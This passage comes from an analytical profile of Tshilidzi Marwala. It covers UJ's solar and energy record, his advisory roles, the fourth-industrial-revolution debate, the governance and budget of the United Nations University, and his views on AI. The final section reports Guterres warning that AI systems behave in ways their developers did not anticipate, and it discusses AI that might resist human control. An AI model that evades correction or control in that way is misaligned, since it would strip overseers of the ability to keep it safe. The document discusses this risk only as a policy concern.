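UJ had installed 4,450 solar panels since 2020, with a capacity of about 1,700 kilowatts. Its project manager told Green Building Africa that they could produce 4.34 million kilowatt-hours a year, or 8.9% of consumption. That looks optimistic, because it implies over 2,500 kilowatt-hours for each kilowatt of panels, while rooftop panels in Johannesburg usually produce about 1,800. At that rate, the share would be around 6%. In its energy accounts for 2022, the University of Johannesburg (2023) gives 6.5%. Press reports that the university was, or would soon be, "grid positive" are even less accurate, because the term normally means producing more electricity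 than one uses.

By 2022 the panels were running on all four campuses, but the larger savings came from using less electricity. Consumption in 2022 was 29% below the 2015 level, according to the University of Johannesburg (2023), which also credits efficient lighting and occupancy sensors. In 2021, with campuses still partly empty, the saving was 38% (University of Johannesburg, 2022). When people came back, electricity use rose by 13% and the carbon footprint by 18%, although UJ had aimed to cut its footprint by 11% that year.

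### Advice to governments

Marwala's first major advisory post came before he joined UJ. In 2007 he chaired the Local Loop Unbundling Committee, which advised South Africa's communications minister on competition in fixed-line telephony. The local loop is the pair of copper wires between a telephone exchange and a customer's home or office. Telkom, the former monopoly, owned almost all of these wires, and laying a second set would have cost its rivals far too much. Unbundling requires the owner to rent its lines to competitors, who can take over the whole line, use only the part of its capacity that carries internet traffic, or buy a finished data connection.

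The committee recommended opening Telkom's lines to competitors, as the European Union had required of its own former monopolies since 2001. The government set a deadline of November 2011, but Telkom resisted, the regulator chose to move in stages, and full unbundling never happened. Mobile and fibre networks eventually gave many customers an alternative to the copper lines. The advice was conventional and sound, and the committee had little to do with its failure.

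President Cyril Ramaphosa chaired the Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, with Marwala as deputy chair. In its 2020 report, the commission recommended investment in skills and digital infrastructure, support for new industries, a review of outdated laws, and a national AI institute.

The clearest result is the institute, which the communications ministry launched in late November 2022 with UJ and Tshwane University of Technology. Each university hosts a hub. UJ's was to work on areas such as mining, retail, banking and energy, and Tshwane's on areas such as car manufacturing, farming and health care. To save time and money, the hubs would build on work the universities were already doing. So Marwala's own university benefited from a recommendation by a commission he had helped to lead. Namibia's president, Hage Geingob, appointed him to a similar task force there.

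Marwala also belonged to the World Health Organization's expert group on the ethics of AI for health, which published its guidance in 2021. The group set out six principles, under which developers and health services should protect patients' autonomy, promote safety and well-being, make systems understandable, keep people accountable for them, include everyone fairly, and keep the systems effective and sustainable. The guidance does not bind governments. In 2024 the WHO added recommendations on generative AI, which was barely used in medicine when the group wrote the original guidance.

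### The dispute over the 4IR

Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum, did the most to popularize the idea of a fourth industrial revolution, and published a book on it in 2016. He argued that digital, physical and biological technologies were merging, and that the change was too fast and broad to be a continuation of the computer age.

Ian Moll, an education researcher at Wits, has made the most thorough case against this in South Africa, in a series of articles since 2021. He argues that an industrial revolution transforms work, social relations and culture as well as technology, as steam power and factories did. He finds that the technologies usually listed under the 4IR extend the digital revolution of the late twentieth century, which is usually counted as the third industrial revolution. He regards the 4IR as an ideology that makes one view of the economic future seem inevitable.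 The danger for education is that universities reorganise themselves around the supposed needs of industry without asking whether the forecast is right or whom it serves.

Marwala's case is mainly practical. He argues in the Bizcommunity article that the 4IR will transform society and may even make people irrelevant, so it has to be in the curriculum to make students adaptable. This argument applies whether AI belongs to a third revolution or a fourth, because students who will work alongside AI should understand something about it. AI has also advanced enormously since Moll began writing, which makes it harder to dismiss as a continuation of earlier technology. Moll's historical point is more durable, because powerful technology does not by itself show that society has changed as the theory predicts.

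Moll's criticism does apply to the way UJ taught and measured the 4IR. In the first unit of the AI course, students explain how the 4IR differs from earlier revolutions, which assumes that a fourth revolution is happening. The brochure lists no unit on the argument that it isn't, although the final unit covers both utopian and dystopian views of AI. UJ also set targets for "4IR" work. In 2022 it counted 658 research publications on the 4IR, against a target of 265, and 161 academic initiatives that advanced it. Because the term is so loose, a university can reach targets like these partly by relabelling existing work.

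In his draft plan for the years to 2035, Marwala's successor, Letlhokwa Mpedi, put societal impact and sustainability first and made the 4IR part of a broader second theme, "technology for the future". The university still used the term 4IR in its publicity in late 2025, when *UJ Insight* (2025) described its ambition to become Africa's 4IR hub.

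## Leading the United Nations University since 2023

UNU is more loosely organised than UJ and much smaller. It has funding for 194 staff posts, plus contractors, while UJ had nearly 6,000 staff. UNU had about 300 students in 2021. Its 13 institutes have their own directors and budgets, and many depend on the government of the country they are in. UNU advises governments and the rest of the UN but regulates nothing, so its Rector has to work mostly by persuasion and fundraising.

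### Appointment

The *UNU Charter*, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1973, sets out how the UN chooses the university's Rector. A committee of five draws up a list of three to five candidates. Three of the committee's members, including the chair, come from the Council, UNU's governing board. The UN Secretary-General and the head of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, each appoint one of the other two. The Council can approve the list or send it back. The list is alphabetical, so the Council does not formally rank the candidates. The Secretary-General then appoints one of them, with the agreement of UNESCO's head.

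The international search mentioned in Marwala's biographies ended with a short list, from which Secretary-General António Guterres chose him. Guterres announced the appointment on 25 July 2022, and United Nations University (UNU) published the news a day later. Guterres said he looked forward to drawing on Marwala's expertise and to building on the work of David Malone, under whom UNU had become the UN's "policy-focused think tank".

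Marwala's five-year term runs to the end of February 2028. The Charter allows one further five-year term, and Malone served two terms. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so the next Secretary-General will probably make any decision on a second term for Marwala.

### What the Rector can decide

The Rector directs UNU's staff, proposes the budget, negotiates with governments and normally appoints the institutes' directors. The newest director, Shizuka Hashimoto, specializes in biodiversity and land use and took over the sustainability institute in Tokyo (UNU-IAS) on 1 December 2026, according to the institute's announcement.

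The Council, which supervises Marwala as Rector, approves the budget and the work programme, sets general policy, and has to agree before UNU opens a new institute. According to United Nations University's *UNU Council*, it has twelve appointed members, who serve as individuals and do not represent their countries. The other four members are Marwala, the UN Secretary-General, and the heads of UNESCO and UNITAR, the UN's training institute.

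Marwala has little freedom to move money between institutes. Under the rules in United Nations University's *UNU Work Programme and Budget Estimates for the Biennium 2026-2027* (2025), he can transfer up to 15% of the central budget to them. That budget, $27.3 million over two years, covers headquarters, a policy research centre in New York and an office in Bonn. He can therefore redirect at most about $4.1 million, or 3.5% of UNU's total. He can also shift up to 15% of a budget line within the central budget or an institute's budget, create posts if there is money for them, and accept extra funds for work the Council has already approved.

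Host governments and donors have at least as much influence over what an institute can do. The Tokyo sustainability institute, for example, expects $7.7 million of its $9.3 million budget to come from grants for particular projects. Its main ministerial donors, including Japan's education and environment ministries, are planning significant cuts. For 2026–2027, headquarters gave the institute $150,000 of its own investment income, less than 2% of the institute's budget.

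### The budget and the UN's cash crisis

UNU's budget for 2026–2027 is $118.3 million, or about $59 million a year. One paragraph of the budget paper gives $119.3 million, but the tables and more detailed sections give the lower figure. UNU's *Budget and Finance* page describes the budget as approved.

| Source of income, 2026–2027 | US$ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Endowment | 35.9 | 30% |
| General contributions, mainly from host governments | 32.0 | 27% |
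| Grants for particular projects | 30.5 | 26% |
| Surplus from earlier years | 14.1 | 12% |
| Overheads charged to projects, rent and other income | 5.8 | 5% |

The total is 4.2% higher than the original budget for 2024–2025, but this is weak evidence of growth because UNU counts only money it is already sure of. In each of the last four two-year periods, outside funding exceeded the estimate by 36% to 56%. In 2022–2023, UNU spent $120.9 million, slightly more than it now plans to spend.

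The endowment provides the steadiest income. The Council lets UNU withdraw each year up to 5% of the fund's five-year average value, and UNU currently takes 4.5%. At that rate, income of $35.9 million over two years implies an average fund value of about $400 million. Nine of UNU's units outside the centre have a share in the fund. Those with no endowment, or only a small one, depend on governments and donors who may change their minds.

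UNU has so far avoided the worst of the UN's funding crisis. It receives nothing from the UN's regular budget, which member states fund through compulsory contributions. In September 2025 the UN proposed cutting that budget by 15.1% for 2026 and the posts it funds by 18.8%, according to IISD, a sustainable-development think tank. Three months later, UNU increased its funded posts from 190 to 194 in its own budget.

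The crisis can still affect UNU indirectly. Some governments are spending less on development research, and UNU expects a smaller contribution from Finland to its development economics institute in Helsinki. UN agencies that rent offices in its Tokyo building may leave or take less space. UNU also expects 17% less in project grants than it did two years earlier, though mainly because a large climate programme in Bonn is ending. Higher pledges from Germany and Canada more than make up for this on paper. The water institute near Toronto has more than doubled its budget, to $8.8 million, partly by drawing on its savings.

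UNU as a whole is also drawing down its savings. It expected to have an uncommitted surplus of $28.3 million at the end of 2025 and plans to spend half of it by the end of 2027. By its own count, this reduces its reserve from nine months of spending to four. UNU describes this as a deliberate reduction of an excessive surplus, which is reasonable, but the remaining surplus would cover only one more drawdown of the same size. UNU may not need another if its income exceeds estimates again.

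UN80, Guterres's programme to reduce duplication across the UN, could matter more in the long run. UNU and UNITAR jointly lead its work on training and research, one of seven areas under review. This gives Marwala a say in reforms that could change UNU's structure and finances. The reforms were still undecided in December 2025, and UNU did not budget for them.

### Strategy and new institutes

UNU's strategic plan for 2025–2029 is the first of Marwala's rectorship. Its three priorities, "knowledge, partnerships and impact", are broad enough to suit almost any research organisation, but the change in research themes is more definite. The plan adds "transformative technologies", Marwala's own field, to the previous plan's three themes of peace and security, social and economic development, and the environment. The new theme resembles the 4IR strategy at UJ.

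UNU's budget has shifted towards technology less than its plan has. The two units that specialise in digital technology, in Macau and in Guimarães, Portugal, together have $9.9 million for 2026–2027, about 8% of UNU's budget. The Helsinki institute alone has $19.7 million. Other institutes also work on technology, so the share spent on it is higher than 8%, but UNU still mainly researches development and the environment.

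UNU has also begun to set up hubs inside existing universities, which agree to work with one of its institutes on research and teaching. It has opened hubs in North America, Europe and Africa, and expects to add more there and in Asia and Latin America. Hubs are a cheap way for UNU to expand because they can use the host university's staff and facilities. A new institute needs a building, a treaty and a long-term source of income, and the Council has urged caution about creating any without a substantial endowment.

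The most ambitious planned institute, in Bologna, will specialise in big data and AI. Preparations began before Marwala arrived, with a feasibility study in 2022. In June 2023, the Council authorised him to start negotiations, and United Nations University's *New UNU Institute in Italy Will Drive Global Collaboration in Big Data* announced the terms. Italy pledged $40 million to the endowment, and Italy and the Emilia-Romagna region would together pay a further €2.5 million a year in running costs for ten years.

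Marwala is sometimes credited with securing $65 million for the institute. This figure probably comes from adding $40 million to €25 million as if both were in dollars. At the exchange rate of the time, the correct total was about $67 million. These were pledges, and most of the money for running costs was to arrive over a decade. The earlier feasibility study also means the credit is not Marwala's alone. If Italy keeps to the terms, the institute will eventually have $4 million to $5 million a year, which is more than the Macau institute has now but only about half the budget of the Helsinki institute. About $1.8 million of this will come from the endowment at the current rate of withdrawal.

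UNU first hoped to open the institute in the second half of 2024, but it did not sign the agreements with Italy until 12 December 2025. United Nations University's *UNU Signs Agreements to Establish New Institute Focused on Big Data* (2025) gave the second half of 2026 as the earliest opening date, provided the Italian Parliament ratified the agreements. In July 2026, Marwala still described the opening as in the future, according to United Nations University. An article from United Nations University calls the institute "established" as of December 2025, but the parties had only signed the agreements by then. Researchers there are supposed to experiment with and test AI systems as well as discuss how to govern them, which is more hands-on than most UN work on AI.

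A second new institute, in the Hungarian town of Kőszeg, will study the causes of war, the conditions for lasting peace and the effects of new technologies. The Rector and the Council share decisions about such institutes. In March 2025 Marwala appointed five experts to assess the proposal, and in June the Council considered their report and authorised him to negotiate. According to D&T's *New UN University Institute to be Set Up in Kőszeg* (2025), UNU and Hungary signed a host country agreement that November. UNU's budget paper of 4 December nevertheless describes the institute as still under discussion, most likely because the two sides needed other agreements as well and had not yet settled the funding.

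### Views on AI

Marwala also advises the Secretary-General as a member of the UN Scientific Advisory Board (Tammik, 2023, *Insights from UNU Rector Tshilidzi Marwala on the governance of AI*). Guterres created the board in 2023 and reserved a seat on it for the UNU Rector. Marwala has also co-written UNU technology briefs, including one on AI governance and one on synthetic data, which computers generate for purposes such as training AI.

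Marwala often argues that an accurate AI system is not necessarily a truthful one. He made this argument at a 2025 conference in Macau, described in United Nations University's *UNU Rector AI Lecture Series II*, and again the following July at a UJ law conference. *'Accuracy Is Not Truth'* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that he warned the law conference against relying on AI that works by probability. His own cylinder work at Wits shows how a high score can mislead when the test set is uneven. In Macau, he also discussed conflicts between good aims, such as transparency and safety. Publishing how an AI system works lets outsiders check it but can help people misuse it.

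His advice to ordinary users follows from this. "You are not supposed to trust AI," he says in the United Nations' July 2026 podcast *Use AI responsibly for a better world*. He tells people to use it, but to doubt it and check its answers against other sources. This is sensible when checking is easy, but harder to follow when AI does work that the user could not do or judge, which is increasingly common.

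He recommends that lawmakers take something like the course he introduced at UJ. At the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance that month, he said they needed a basic understanding of the technology to write lasting rules but did not have to become AI engineers, according to United Nations University.

Marwala's fullest recent statement of his position is *The Future of AI Is Everyone's Responsibility*, from October 2026. He names three main challenges. One is accountability when an algorithm wrongly rejects a job applicant or recommends the wrong treatment. He wants human oversight, ways to contest decisions, and remedies for people harmed. Another is environmental impact. He cites an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres could use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, and argues that regulators should count the impact of every stage from mining to disposal.

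The third challenge is inequality. Marwala argues that poorer countries may come to depend on foreign computers, models and data, and that AI trained mostly on data from rich societies may get tropical farming wrong or neglect smaller languages. He told UN Today that he was still waiting for a language model that could speak Venda, his mother tongue. He also cites an out-of-date estimate, from a report published in 2020, that two-thirds of school-age children have no internet at home.

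The three challenges do not include loss of human control over AI. Marwala calls for human oversight to correct unfair or mistaken decisions, which is a different problem from controlling a system that resists correction. He also asks for independent scientific evidence to replace both "technological hype and exaggerated fears", but does not say in that passage which fears he means.

Guterres put more emphasis on control at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026. He called on governments to begin talks on a shared framework for managing AI risks, allAfrica reported. The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. He warned that AI systems were behaving in ways their developers had not always anticipated, and that some leading developers were raising the alarm.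 He said AI models must not develop faster than people's ability to control their safety.

Like Marwala, Guterres wants AI to reduce inequality, and he has proposed a fund to help countries build their own expertise. Marwala's call for common international safeguards is compatible with the Bridgetown proposal. The two men differ mainly in what they treat as urgent. Marwala's three challenges are well chosen for the harms AI already causes, especially in poorer countries, but his list looks incomplete when some of the companies building the most powerful systems worry that they may not be able to control them. His demand for independent scientific evaluation is a good reason to include that risk, because nobody can know without testing whether the fear is exaggerated.
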